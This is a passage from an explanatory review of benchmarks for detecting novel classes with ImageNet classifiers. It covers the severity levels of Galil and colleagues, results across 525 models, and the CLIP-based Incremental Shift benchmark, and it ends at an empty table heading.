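- duplicates, such as "hen", which has one WordNet entry among the training classes and another outside them
- classes with fewer than 200 pictures

Two further filters are optional. One removes animals, such as the viceroy, that only an expert could tell from a training class. The other removes man-made objects that look like a training class in photographs but have a different use, as with cue balls and ping-pong balls. By default, Galil and colleagues keep the look-alike animals as extremely hard novel classes.

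All these filters apply to whole classes, so a single picture that shows a training class can still get through. A class with many such pictures will tend to land in the hardest levels, because the classifier correctly recognizes the training class in them with high confidence.

The remaining steps are:

1. Pick 200 pictures of each class at random, and set aside 150 for estimation and 50 for testing.
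2. Run the classifier on the 150 estimation pictures and average its confidence. This average is the severity score of the class.
3. Sort the classes from the lowest severity score to the highest.
4. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time.
5. Keep the windows at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are severity levels 0 to 10.
6. For each level, measure the AUROC with the 50 test pictures of each class against ImageNet's validation pictures.

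In symbols, the severity score of a novel class y is:

s(y) = (1/150) Σ κ(x), summed over the 150 estimation pictures of y

Here κ is the confidence score, usually the maximum softmax probability. A high s(y) means the classifier tends to be confident about pictures of y, so they are hard to flag with a detector that uses κ.

The window has 1,000 classes to match ImageNet-1K. At 50 pictures per class, each level compares 50,000 novel pictures with 50,000 from the training classes. Searching every set of 1,000 classes would be impossible, because the number of ways to choose 1,000 from 20,000 has more than 1,700 digits. Sorting the classes first and using a window leaves fewer than 20,000 candidate sets, each containing classes with similar scores.

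Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, give the numbers for an earlier version of the method, which lacked the filters for duplicates and part–whole pairs. It had 12,563 classes and therefore 12,563 − 1,000 + 1 = 11,564 windows. Each level contains 1,000 classes, about 8% of the total, and neighbouring levels start about 1,156 classes apart, so they do not overlap. The later filters reduce the number of classes and bring the levels closer together. If fewer than 11,000 classes remained, neighbouring levels would begin to share classes.

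The split between estimation and test pictures matters because a class can get a high average partly by chance, if its 150 estimation pictures happen to include many confusing ones. This chance effect does not carry over to the 50 test pictures. ImageNet-O lacks this safeguard for ResNet-50, which is tested on the same pictures it helped select.

### A miniature version

Suppose a classifier has two training classes, monarch and bagel, and there are six novel classes. The window then covers two classes. The table gives invented severity scores for two such classifiers. No score is below 0.5, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

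| Novel class | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Snow shovel | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Lighthouse | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Wheel | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Donut | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Swallowtail butterfly | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Viceroy | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The list for model 1 is already in order. Its five windows are shovel and lighthouse, lighthouse and wheel, wheel and donut, donut and swallowtail, and swallowtail and viceroy. The 0th, 50th and 100th percentiles are the first, third and fifth windows. The same steps for model 2 give different levels:

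| Level | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | snow shovel, lighthouse | lighthouse, snow shovel |
| Middle | wheel, donut | swallowtail, donut |
| Hardest | swallowtail, viceroy | wheel, viceroy |

Both models have trouble with the viceroy. Model 2 also mistakes wheels for bagels, so the wheel is in its hardest level, while model 1 has it in the middle.

### Difficulty built in by construction

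For almost any classifier, the AUROC will fall from level 0 to level 10, because the method sorts the classes by the same score that the detector uses. The high levels contain the classes with high average confidence, and the detector fails on pictures that get high confidence. A falling curve is therefore not evidence that novel classes become harder to detect as they become more similar to the training classes. The WordNet ranking behind the Easy and Hard classes used no classifier's output, so the lower AUROC found on the Hard classes was not built in by the ranking method.

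The height of the curve is still informative, because sorting fixes the order of the levels but not their AUROCs. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1 at all eleven levels, since even its hardest novel classes would score below every training-class picture. The near-chance results that Galil and colleagues report at level 10 therefore show that those classifiers' scores barely separate the hardest novel classes from the training classes.

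The steepness of the curve shows how much a classifier's performance varies between novel classes. If all of them were equally hard for it, the sorting would reflect only random differences between the estimation pictures, and the curve for the test pictures would be roughly flat. If the curve is steep, the pooled AUROC hides large differences between classes. But the levels are evenly spaced by rank, not by confidence, so a sudden drop between two levels may just mean that few classes have scores in between.

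Two models' curves can also cross, with one model better at level 0, which holds each model's easiest classes, and the other better at level 10, which holds the hardest. This doesn't show which model is better on any particular class, because each model ranks the classes by its own confidence, so the same level can contain different classes for each.

The same problem arises when comparing two scores on one model. Galil and colleagues rebuild the levels for each score, because classes that are hard for softmax in particular could give another score, such as ODIN, an unfair advantage. So ODIN and softmax are tested on different classes at level 10.

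A severity level also does not correspond to a fixed distance in meaning, because a model's confidence may be a poor guide to classes it was not trained on. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead grades test pictures using image features aligned with language.

### Comparing models on different classes

Galil and colleagues defend tailoring the test to each model with an analogy. To compare a fish and a monkey on what each finds hardest, they say, one should make the fish climb and the monkey swim. They also argue that results at level 10 allow models to be compared on the same classes.

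Call the level 10 classes of model A the set Z, and those of model B the set K. Suppose A has the higher AUROC, each model being tested on its own set. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By assumption, AUROC(A, Z) > AUROC(B, K).
2. Z is the hardest set for A, so A does at least as well on any other set, including K. Hence AUROC(A, K) ≥ AUROC(A, Z).
3. It follows that AUROC(A, K) > AUROC(B, K).

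So A beats B on K, even though nobody tested A on K directly. A similar argument works at level 0. If A has the higher AUROC there, it must also beat B on A's easiest classes, because B cannot do better on those classes than on its own easiest ones. Neither argument works for levels 1 to 9, because their classes are neither the hardest nor the easiest for the model.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion applies only to the classes that are hardest for B. B may still do better than A on Z. If two equally good models do badly on different classes, each will probably do better on the classes that are hard for the other.

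Step 2 does give a useful worst case for A, because its AUROC on any 1,000 of the novel classes, with equal numbers of images from each, will not fall below its level 10 result. The same is not true of B, whose AUROC falls below its level 10 result at least on K.

### Where mean confidence and AUROC disagree

Step 2 has a gap because it requires Z to be the set on which A has its lowest AUROC, but the method chooses the classes with the highest mean confidence. Galil and colleagues set aside the error from estimating the mean on a limited number of pictures, but ranking classes by AUROC and by mean confidence can give different results even with unlimited pictures.

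Suppose model A gives every training-class picture a score of 0.9, and there are two novel classes:

| Novel class | Scores | Mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | all pictures 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Y | half 1.0, half 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Every picture of class X scores below every training-class picture, so the detector separates X from the training classes perfectly. Half the pictures of class Y score above all the training-class pictures, so the AUROC for Y is no better than chance. Yet X has the higher mean score, so the method would rank it as harder to detect.

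This can make the comparison between models wrong. With a window of one class, A's hardest level contains only X, with an AUROC of 1.0. Model B also gives 0.9 to every training-class picture. It gives 0.3 to every picture of X, 0.8 to four fifths of the pictures of Y, and 1.0 to the rest. Its mean is 0.3 for X and 0.84 for Y, so its hardest level contains Y, with an AUROC of 0.8. A's AUROC on Y is only 0.5, so B is better on Y, but by the argument A would be better because 1.0 is higher than 0.8.

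This happens because a mean depends on the size of the scores, while AUROC depends only on their order. Squaring all of A's scores keeps the pictures in the same order, so every AUROC stays the same. But the mean for X becomes 0.49 and the mean for Y becomes 0.52, so the two classes swap places. Two detectors that make the same decisions can therefore produce different severity levels.

The rankings by severity score and by AUROC agree if the training-class scores are spread evenly over the range where the novel scores fall. Let G(t) be the share of training-class pictures that score above t. Ignoring ties, a novel class's AUROC is the average of G(t) over the scores t of its pictures, and its severity score is the average of t. Evenly spread training-class scores make G a downward-sloping straight line over that range, so a class with a higher severity score always has a lower AUROC.

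Softmax scores usually do not meet this condition, because a good classifier gives most training-class pictures a top probability close to 1. G then stays near 1 for low scores and drops steeply as the score approaches 1. Raising a novel picture's score from 0.2 to 0.5 therefore changes the mean a lot but hardly changes the AUROC.

The rankings also agree if one class has higher scores than the other at every percentile. This is true, for example, when the two classes' scores have the same spread around different averages. X and Y don't meet this condition because Y has both the highest and the lowest scores.

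Many pairs of real classes probably come close to meeting it, and a few odd ones make little difference to a level of 1,000 classes. Some direct evidence also suggests that the ranking works for large groups. On pictures that weren't used for the sorting, detection got worse from level to level for all 525 classifiers.

The comparison at level 10 is therefore safest when one model leads by a wide margin. Suppose A's AUROC is δ lower on its true hardest set than on Z. Then A's AUROC on K can be at most δ below its AUROC on Z, so the conclusion still holds if A leads B by more than δ. A lead of 0.01 or 0.02 is weak evidence unless someone has checked that δ is smaller.

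Sorting the classes by their AUROC on the estimation pictures instead of by mean confidence would close the gap. Every class has the same number of test pictures, so the 1,000 classes with the lowest AUROCs would then form the set with the lowest pooled AUROC, as step 2 requires, apart from sampling error. Squaring the scores, or any other change that keeps their order, would no longer affect the levels.

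## What the difficulty curves of 525 classifiers showed

Galil and colleagues ran the severity-level test on 525 ImageNet-1K classifiers from two public libraries, torchvision and timm. The models range from small networks for phones to large vision transformers (ViTs), which split a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. All date from before 2023. Unless stated otherwise, the detection score is the maximum softmax probability, and each model has its own eleven severity levels.

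### The fall towards chance

ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer, has the highest AUROC at every level. HyperAI's online leaderboard, *Classification On Imagenet C Ood Class Out Of*, gives its exact AUROC as 0.992 at level 0, 0.929 at level 5 and 0.70 at level 10. The AUROC falls by 0.06 over the first five levels and by 0.23 over the last five.

Galil and colleagues describe detection at level 10 as near chance. That fits most of the models, but a score of 0.70 is clearly better than guessing.

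A single average would hide this drop. Splitting the classes into near and far at the middle level would show part of it, since the near score for ViT-L/32-384 would be between 0.93 and 0.70. But only about a sixth of the classes in the harder half are at level 10, so the easier classes in that half would hide most of the failure.

Some of the failure may come from the test data rather than the models. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from this data by eye and found that 38.2% of the clear cases showed an object from a training class. A perfect detector would accept such pictures, so its AUROC for separating them from the training-class pictures would be about 0.5. If the same share applied at level 10, the highest possible AUROC there would be about 1 − 0.382/2 = 0.81. The true share at level 10 is unknown, but it could well be higher, because classifiers tend to be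 confident about pictures that show a training class.

### Whether the same models stay on top

Galil and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the best models tends to stay similar across levels, so that a few levels are usually enough to choose a model. They support this with Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. These are some of their values:

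| Level | Correlation with level 0 | With level 5 | With level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.846 | 0.376 |
| 2 | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.993 | 0.549 |
| 6 | 0.831 | 0.993 | 0.603 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.963 | 0.675 |
| 9 | 0.690 | 0.888 | 0.812 |
| 10 | 0.376 | 0.576 | 1 |

The claim holds for levels 0 to 8, where every two levels correlate at 0.78 or more, but not for level 10. Level 10 correlates at only 0.81 even with level 9, while most other neighbouring levels correlate at 0.96 to 0.99.

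If the AUROCs are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.993 means that two randomly chosen models keep their order about 96% of the time. The figure falls to about 70% at a correlation of 0.576 and about 63% at 0.376, where chance would give 50%. So a model's ranking at the median level poorly predicts its ranking on the hardest classes, and its ranking at the easiest level is an even worse predictor.

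Part of the mismatch may be noise. If many models are close to chance at level 10, small differences can move a model many places in the ranking. Pictures that show training classes could also change the order. Still, someone who needs to detect the hardest classes should look at the results for level 10 itself.

A near/far benchmark would probably not have shown this. Most of the classes in its near half would come from difficulty levels where the models rank much as they do on the far half, so the two halves would give similar rankings.

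The top of the ranking is more stable, with one model leading at all eleven levels. In the 2022 version of the study, which covered 484 models and used fewer filters, Galil and colleagues also found that one model led at every level, but it was a different vision transformer, ViT-L/16-384.

### CLIP's lead and where it ends

CLIP is the clearest case of a model whose rank changes with the difficulty level. Galil and colleagues used it without any training on ImageNet-1K and scored each picture by its cosine similarity to the closest class name. The best CLIP model, ResNet-50x64, had a higher mean AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other models, but at level 10 its AUROC was below the median.

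Those models differ in size and design, so the researchers also compared three ResNet-50 networks with different training. One followed torchvision's standard recipe, one also learned from unlabelled pictures, and one was a CLIP model. CLIP was ahead up to level 6 and behind above it, and its lead was wide at the low levels.

Judged by its average alone, CLIP would seem a good choice for almost any use. A near/far split would show that its lead shrinks on near classes, but the difficulty levels just above the middle, where CLIP still does well, would raise its near score.

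Galil and colleagues suggest that shared words in class names are the cause. "Viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" both contain "butterfly", so their text embeddings are close. CLIP may place a picture of any butterfly near the text "monarch butterfly", even if the insect looks different. An ordinary classifier doesn't use the names and should confuse butterflies only if they look alike. The higher levels may contain more novel classes whose descriptions resemble those of training classes, which would explain why CLIP does worse there relative to other classifiers.

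This hypothesis would be easy to test by replacing "monarch butterfly" with the Latin name, *Danaus plexippus*, and checking whether CLIP still gives high scores to other butterflies.

Newer evidence supports part of it. CLIP's weakness on very similar classes also appears when all models are tested on the same pictures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents 655 pictures from ImageNet-1K's validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. Many show close relatives of a training class. On these pictures, CLIP-L/14, one of the original CLIP models, had an AUROC of at most 0.727, compared with 0.742 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Newer CLIP-type models reached up to 0.811, but the best ImageNet classifier reached 0.842.

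Rozumnyi and colleagues then gave eight CLIP-type models a longer list of names. With only the training classes on the list, the models wrongly accepted 77.8% of the novel pictures on average, at a threshold that accepts 95% of training-class pictures. Adding the correct names of the novel classes reduced the rate to 13.8%, so the picture embeddings evidently contain enough information to tell the classes apart. But when "viceroy butterfly" is missing from the list, the best match for a viceroy is "monarch butterfly". This does not show that the shared word causes the error, since the same thing could happen with two similar animals whose names have nothing in common.

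CLIP's good average also depends on the score used to detect new classes. When Galil and colleagues applied softmax to the similarities, or trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features, detection became mediocre.

### Distillation and pretraining

The researchers also measured how much individual training methods changed the AUROC at each difficulty level by comparing pairs of models that had the same architecture and differed in only one training method.

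Knowledge distillation and pretraining on ImageNet-21K both helped. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher" network. In pretraining, a network learns ImageNet-21K's larger set of classes before it learns the 1,000 training classes. Pretraining helped more up to level 3, and distillation did at most levels above that. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist pictures altered to fool it, made little difference.

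Galil and colleagues point out that ImageNet-O could not have shown this crossover because it has only one level of difficulty. A near/far split probably would have, since pretraining is ahead at most of the easy levels and distillation at most of the hard ones, but it could not have shown that the change happens near level 3.

The position of the crossover is uncertain. In the 2022 version, distillation helped most at every level, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped slightly up to level 6 and hurt above it. The later version has more models and stricter filters, and either change could have changed the result. The number of matched pairs also matters, and when the researchers used such pairs in 2022 to study how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, they warned that they had few pretrained models.

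Why distillation helps is an open question, and Galil and colleagues list it for future research. One possible reason is that the teacher's probabilities contain information about which classes resemble each other, so the student learns to spread its confidence over several classes instead of putting it all on one.

### Novel classes seen in pretraining

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K creates the same problem here as it does for the Easy and Hard classes. A network pretrained on it has already learned to recognize most of the "novel" classes, probably from some of the same pictures.

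This affects the top of the ranking, because several groups of ViTs outperform all other architectures and most of the ViTs in the study had this pretraining. The leak cannot fully explain their lead, since one of these groups was trained without pretraining on a larger dataset.

Earlier exposure to a class could make it easier or harder to detect. A network that once learned to separate viceroys from monarchs may still represent them differently, which would make viceroys easier to flag. Or it may respond strongly to a familiar kind of object and, with no label for it, confidently choose the nearest label it has. Galil and colleagues expected exposure to hurt detection and were surprised that pretraining helped at the lower levels.

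In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect directly. They took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10's ten classes, and tested whether the maximum softmax probability could flag pictures from 30 ImageNet classes. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-100, whose small, blurry pictures differ from anything in the pretraining data.

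| Pretraining | AUROC, ImageNet classes | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Without labels (SwAV) | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Without labels (MoCo v2) | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The three networks perform almost equally on CIFAR-100 but differ widely on the familiar ImageNet classes. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to how the networks arrange their features. Training with labels groups pictures of one class tightly, and the group tends to lie outside the regions that the new classifier assigns to its own classes. Training without labels leaves the pictures more scattered, so some land inside those regions.

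If the same applies to ImageNet-21K, labelled pretraining makes the "novel" classes easier to detect than truly new ones, and the curves of the pretrained models are too high. The comparison is imperfect because Miyai and colleagues changed only the last layer, whereas ImageNet classifiers are often trained further across the whole network, which may make the groups learned in pretraining less distinct.

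The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues point in the same direction. They tested two large recent models on many sets of novel pictures. EVA-02-L learned the ImageNet-21K labels before ImageNet-1K. DINOv3-7B learned from pictures without labels, and the researchers trained only a last layer on top. The table averages the false positive rates, with the best of 21 detectors for each model and test set:

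| Source of the novel pictures | EVA-02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K (7 test sets) | 24.8% | 36.3% |
| Mainly other collections (6 test sets) | 18.4% | 19.6% |

EVA-02-L leads by 11 percentage points on the ImageNet classes it was trained to classify, and by about one point on other classes. A generally better model should have a clear lead on both. A leak from that training would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove a leak, because the models also differ in other ways.

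The matched pairs of Galil and colleagues cannot separate the benefit of more training data from the benefit of having seen the test classes. An experiment could separate the two by pretraining a network on half of the extra ImageNet-21K classes and comparing its detection of those classes with its detection of the other half.

### ODIN and the maximum logit

For most of the study the score stays fixed and the model varies. Galil and colleagues also changed the score, rebuilding the levels each time. HyperAI lists these AUROCs for ViT-L/32-384:

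| Score | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.9958 | 0.9632 | 0.7748 |
| ODIN | 0.9955 | 0.9589 | 0.7635 |
| Entropy | 0.9948 | 0.9514 | 0.7332 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.9947 | 0.9478 | 0.7120 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.9915 | 0.9293 | 0.70 |

Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and a more even spread suggests that the picture is novel. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network 30 times with random parts switched off, averages the probabilities and takes the entropy of the average.

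The leaderboard figures match those in the paper. Galil and colleagues report that ODIN improves the AUROC of this model by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10, and that the maximum logit improves it by 10.6%. These percentages are relative, so the 9% gain is a rise from 0.70 to 0.7635, or 6.35 points of AUROC.

They conclude that ODIN barely helps this model at level 0 and helps a great deal at level 10. But an AUROC of 0.9915 can rise by at most 0.0085. We can also measure the gain by how many mistakes the new score removes. One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the novel picture wrongly gets the higher score, ignoring ties.

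| Softmax to ODIN | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in AUROC | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.064 |
| Wrongly ordered pairs with softmax | 0.85% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Wrongly ordered pairs with ODIN | 0.45% | 4.1% | 24% |
| Share of mistakes removed | 47% | 42% | 21% |

By this measure, ODIN helps most at level 0, where it removes almost half the mistakes. Both descriptions are correct. The gain in AUROC matters more to someone who expects many hard classes, because it measures how many more pairs ODIN ranks correctly. The share of mistakes removed better shows how much of the problem ODIN solves at each level.

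The five scores rank in the same order at all three levels, so a single average would be enough to choose the maximum logit for this model. It would not be enough for other models, because ODIN helps some a lot and harms others, and for some the benefit changes with the level. The researchers used one ODIN setting for every model, a temperature of 2 and a very small pixel shift, which they chose using seven models for the best average over all levels. Settings tuned to one model or level might work better.

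The maximum logit is generally an even less safe choice. It gives the best result in the study with ViT-L/32-384, and other ViTs gain from it too, but most of the 525 models do worse with it than with softmax. This conflicts with earlier advice, based on tests of far fewer networks, to prefer the maximum logit when there are many classes.

Plain entropy, one of the two entropy-based scores, beats softmax for the median model at every level except 7, 8 and 9. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, helps most at the low levels, especially for MobileNets, a family of small networks, but ViTs gain more from it at the high levels.

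### Accuracy as a predictor

In this study, more accurate classifiers are usually better at detecting new classes. The Spearman correlation between accuracy on the training classes and AUROC is between 0.6 and 0.73 at difficulty levels 0 to 8, and weaker at levels 9 and 10. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, the correlation is only 0.34 to 0.43.

At level 10, the best predictor of detection is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on training-class pictures. Galil and colleagues measure this with another AUROC, the chance that a correctly labelled picture gets a higher confidence than a wrongly labelled one. Among the most accurate fifth of models, this measure correlates with detection at 0.54 to 0.77. This makes sense because detecting the hardest novel classes depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

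Overall, the correlation between accuracy and average AUROC is 0.65. This describes most levels fairly well but hides the change at the top. Mislabelled test pictures may contribute to that change. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that a strong model can be penalised for being justifiably confident when it recognises a training-class object in the background of a supposedly novel picture, while a weaker model is rewarded for missing the object.

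The correlation also doesn't mean that raising a model's accuracy will improve its detection, because the 525 models also differ in architecture, size and training data. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet-1K, averaging the AUROC over 21 detectors and eight test sets. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (correlation 0.38), and got slightly worse above that (−0.08). Over all 56 models the correlation was 0.04.

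Their results also suggest why accuracy matters more for softmax than for some other scores. The averaging rule for AUROC also applies when one splits the training-class pictures into those that the model labels correctly and those it gets wrong. If the accuracy is a, then:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

For the maximum softmax probability, Krumpl and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.907 for correctly labelled pictures and 0.677 for wrongly labelled ones. If both values stayed the same, raising the accuracy by ten percentage points would add 0.1 × (0.907 − 0.677) = 0.023 to the overall AUROC, because fewer training-class pictures would get a low score. GRAM, a detector that compares patterns of activity across the network's layers, had an average of 0.897 for both groups, so higher accuracy would not raise its AUROC in this way. Galil and colleagues measured the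 correlation using softmax, so part of it probably comes from this effect.

### Hard for one model, easy for another

The levels also show which classes are hard for each model to detect. Galil and colleagues report that most novel classes appear at each level from 0 to 10 for at least one model. They conclude that difficulty is usually subjective and varies greatly between models. Finding this required comparing which classes each model had at each level, because AUROC scores don't identify the classes, however finely the scores are graded.

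This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a single unusual model out of 525 is enough to put a class in a level. Suppose a class has a 1% chance of falling in the hardest level for any given model. If the models were independent, the chance of it falling there for at least one model would be 1 − 0.99⁵²⁵, or about 99.5%. A class could therefore be easy for nearly every model and still meet the criterion. Correlating the severity scores of pairs of models would show more directly how much they agree.

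The models do agree on some classes. A few, including the viceroy butterfly, reach level 10 for most or even all models. In the 2022 version, all the models had some classes in common at level 10, but none at any level from 0 to 9.

The viceroy's resemblance to the monarch is the obvious reason for shared mistakes, but it does not explain all of them. In the 2022 version, 105 of the 484 models labelled one viceroy photograph "fox squirrel". Networks with different designs can evidently pick up the same misleading cue in a picture.

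The viceroy also shows a limit to the benefit of pretraining. ImageNet-21K has a viceroy class, so many of these models had learned to classify the butterfly during pretraining. Yet they misclassify most viceroy pictures as monarchs, as the other models do.

### Newer models

The code for building the levels is public and works with any ImageNet-1K classifier. Recent studies have tended to use fixed test sets instead. Krumpl and colleagues revisited the link with accuracy in 2026 without using severity levels. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a fixed set of 10,350 pictures, which they credit to Galil and colleagues, and reported one pooled result per model. The best of 21 detectors gave these figures:

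| Model | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.864 | 56.8% |
| ViT-B/16-384 | 0.952 | 20.9% |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.943 | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.964 | 15.3% |
| EVA-02-L | 0.966 | 13.8% |

These results cannbe plotted on the earlier curves, because every model is tested on the same pictures and the set is not divided by difficulty. They do show that newer and larger models perform much better than ResNet-50 on average. DINOv3-7B still does worse than EVA-02-L, although it has about 6.7 billion parameters, roughly 22 times as many, perhaps again because EVA-02-L was trained on ImageNet-21K labels.

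Detection of the hardest new classes has improved less. On the 655 pictures from ImageNet-1K's validation set, EVA-02-L has an AUROC of 0.842 and wrongly accepts 65% of the novel pictures, so its severity curve would probably still drop steeply at the top levels.

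## Sorting images by distance in CLIP's embedding space

WordNet distance and severity levels both grade whole classes, so every picture in a class gets the same grade. But one class can contain very different pictures. Some photographs labelled "athlete" show mostly a T-shirt, which a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K can recognize.

The Incremental Shift benchmark grades each picture separately. Xingming Long, Jie Zhang, Shiguang Shan and Xilin Chen introduced it in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The benchmark uses CLIP's features to place 11.6 million ImageNet-21K pictures on two scales, one for how far a picture's content lies from ImageNet-1K and one for how far its style does.

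### The sorites argument

The benchmark is motivated by the sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand from a heap leaves a heap, but if you keep removing grains, eventually there is no heap, and no single grain marks the change. The researchers argue that "novel" is vague in the same way, because nobody can say exactly how different a picture must be from the training data to count as novel. They propose measuring the difference instead, as one might count the missing grains.

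Class labels seem to offer a sharp line, but the researchers point to three problems with them:

- two labels can mean nearly the same thing, such as "African elephant" and "African bush elephant"
- one label can include another, as "food" includes "corn"
- a label can leave out part of the picture, such as the athlete's T-shirt

Bitterwolf and colleagues dealt with such cases by checking images by hand. The researchers object that this takes a lot of work and depends on the checkers' judgement.

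The argument works better for some classes than for others. It is unclear whether a picture of corn labeled "food" belongs to a new class, but a viceroy is definitely not a monarch, however similar they look. For the viceroy, distance can only indicate how hard the two butterflies are to tell apart.

When the benchmark computes an AUROC for a group of pictures, it treats every picture in the group as novel, including the corn. At the lowest semantic level, an AUROC near 0.5 may therefore mean that the detector is right to accept many of the pictures.

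### Separating content from style

CLIP's features mix information about the object in a picture with information about its style. A sketch of a dog and a photograph of a truck are both some distance from a photograph of a dog, and the distance alone does not show which one differs in content. The researchers separate the two kinds of information with a method called Language Aligned Image feature Decomposition. It learns from text because it is easy to change the object or style in a sentence, while few large picture collections have style labels.

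The method has five steps:

1. Combine an ImageNet-21K label with a style phrase from the usual CLIP prompts to make a standard text, such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Write one variant with a new object, "a photo of a truck", and one with a new style, "a sketch of a dog".
3. Multiply the CLIP features of each text by a square matrix W. The first half of the resulting numbers is the semantic half, and the second is the covariate half.
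4. Train W so that the two dogs are close together in the semantic half and the two photos are close together in the covariate half.
5. Apply the finished matrix to the CLIP features of pictures, which share a space with the text features.

Step 4 uses two triplet losses, so called because each compares three texts:

L_sem = d(standard, new style) − d(standard, new object) + α, in the semantic half

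L_cov = d(standard, new object) − d(standard, new style) + α, in the covariate half

Here d is the cosine distance and α is a fixed margin. Suppose α is 0.2 and, in the semantic half, the photo of a dog is 0.3 from the sketch of a dog and 0.4 from the photo of a truck. Then L_sem is 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.1. Training lowers the loss by moving the sketch closer to the dog photo or the truck photo farther from it.

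A third loss, ‖WᵀW − I‖², keeps W close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the space, so it preserves all lengths and angles. For the features f and g of any two pictures, this means that:

f · g = f_sem · g_sem + f_cov · g_cov

CLIP's similarity score therefore splits exactly into a semantic part and a covariate part, with nothing lost.

To check the split, the researchers used only one half of the features to classify pictures by matching them to the 1,000 ImageNet-1K class names. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

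| Features | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C (corrupted) | ImageNet-R (art and sketches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLIP | 70.1% | 44.4% | 64.8% |
| Semantic half | 67.5% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Covariate half | 7.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| PCA, semantic | 39.2% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| PCA, covariate | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The semantic half keeps nearly all of CLIP's accuracy, and on ImageNet-R it does slightly better than the full features. That makes sense if much of the style information has moved to the other half.

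The separation is incomplete, though. The covariate half's 7.3% accuracy is above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so that half still contains some information about the object. The even split may be one reason, since content and style may not need the same number of dimensions. The check also shows only where the class information is, not whether the covariate half can be used to distinguish a sketch from a photograph.

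### The 8 by 8 grid

The semantic distance of an ImageNet-21K picture is its distance to the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K picture in the semantic half. The covariate distance is the same measure in the other half. The researchers chose the tenth neighbour instead of the nearest because a single odd training picture could otherwise make a novel picture look familiar.

This distance is more like the nearest-class rule for WordNet than like the sum over all classes. A viceroy image gets a low semantic distance if it resembles just ten monarch pictures, whatever the other 999 classes contain.

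The researchers then divided each scale into eight levels, which gives 64 cells. These levels cover roughly equal ranges of distance, whereas severity levels are evenly spaced by rank. A steep drop between two neighbouring distance levels is therefore easier to interpret.

The two distances tend to rise together, as the counts for three of the eight semantic levels show:

| Semantic level | Pictures | In the two lowest covariate levels | In the four highest covariate levels |
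|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 1,001,975 | 90.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1,940,301 | 45.7% | 3.9% |
| 8 (farthest) | 856,255 | 1.8% | 62.2% |

Twelve of the 64 cells contain fewer than 1,000 images, and one is empty. The researchers attribute this to a link between content and style in ImageNet-21K itself. Object information left in the covariate half may also contribute, because an unusual object would then increase both distances.

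### How eight detectors responded

The researchers tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, comparing the pictures in each cell with ImageNet-1K's test pictures. Three of the detectors were the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and KNN. The other five were:

- **MDS**, which measures how far a picture's features lie from the average of each training class, allowing for the spread of the features
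- **GradNorm**, which uses the size of the gradients, meaning how strongly a picture would push the network's weights to change
- **DICE**, which calculates the logits from only the most important weights in the last layer
- **RankFeat**, which first removes the strongest single component of the features
- **ASH**, which first removes a large share of the picture's activations

For each semantic level, the researchers averaged a detector's AUROC over the covariate levels. They then measured how quickly this average changes from level to level, which they call sensitivity. It is the size of the slope of the best-fitting straight line. With eight levels, the slope is:

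slope = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(i − 4.5) / 42

Here xᵢ is the AUROC at level i, in points from 0 to 100, and x̄ is the average over the eight levels. The levels, numbered 1 to 8, average 4.5, and their squared differences from that average sum to 42. A slope of 5 means the AUROC rises by about 5 points, or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, with each level.

The table also gives the rise each slope implies from level 1 to level 8, along with the average AUROC on all the pictures and on the more distant ones.

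| Detector | Slope per semantic level | Rise over seven steps | AUROC, all pictures | AUROC, distant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
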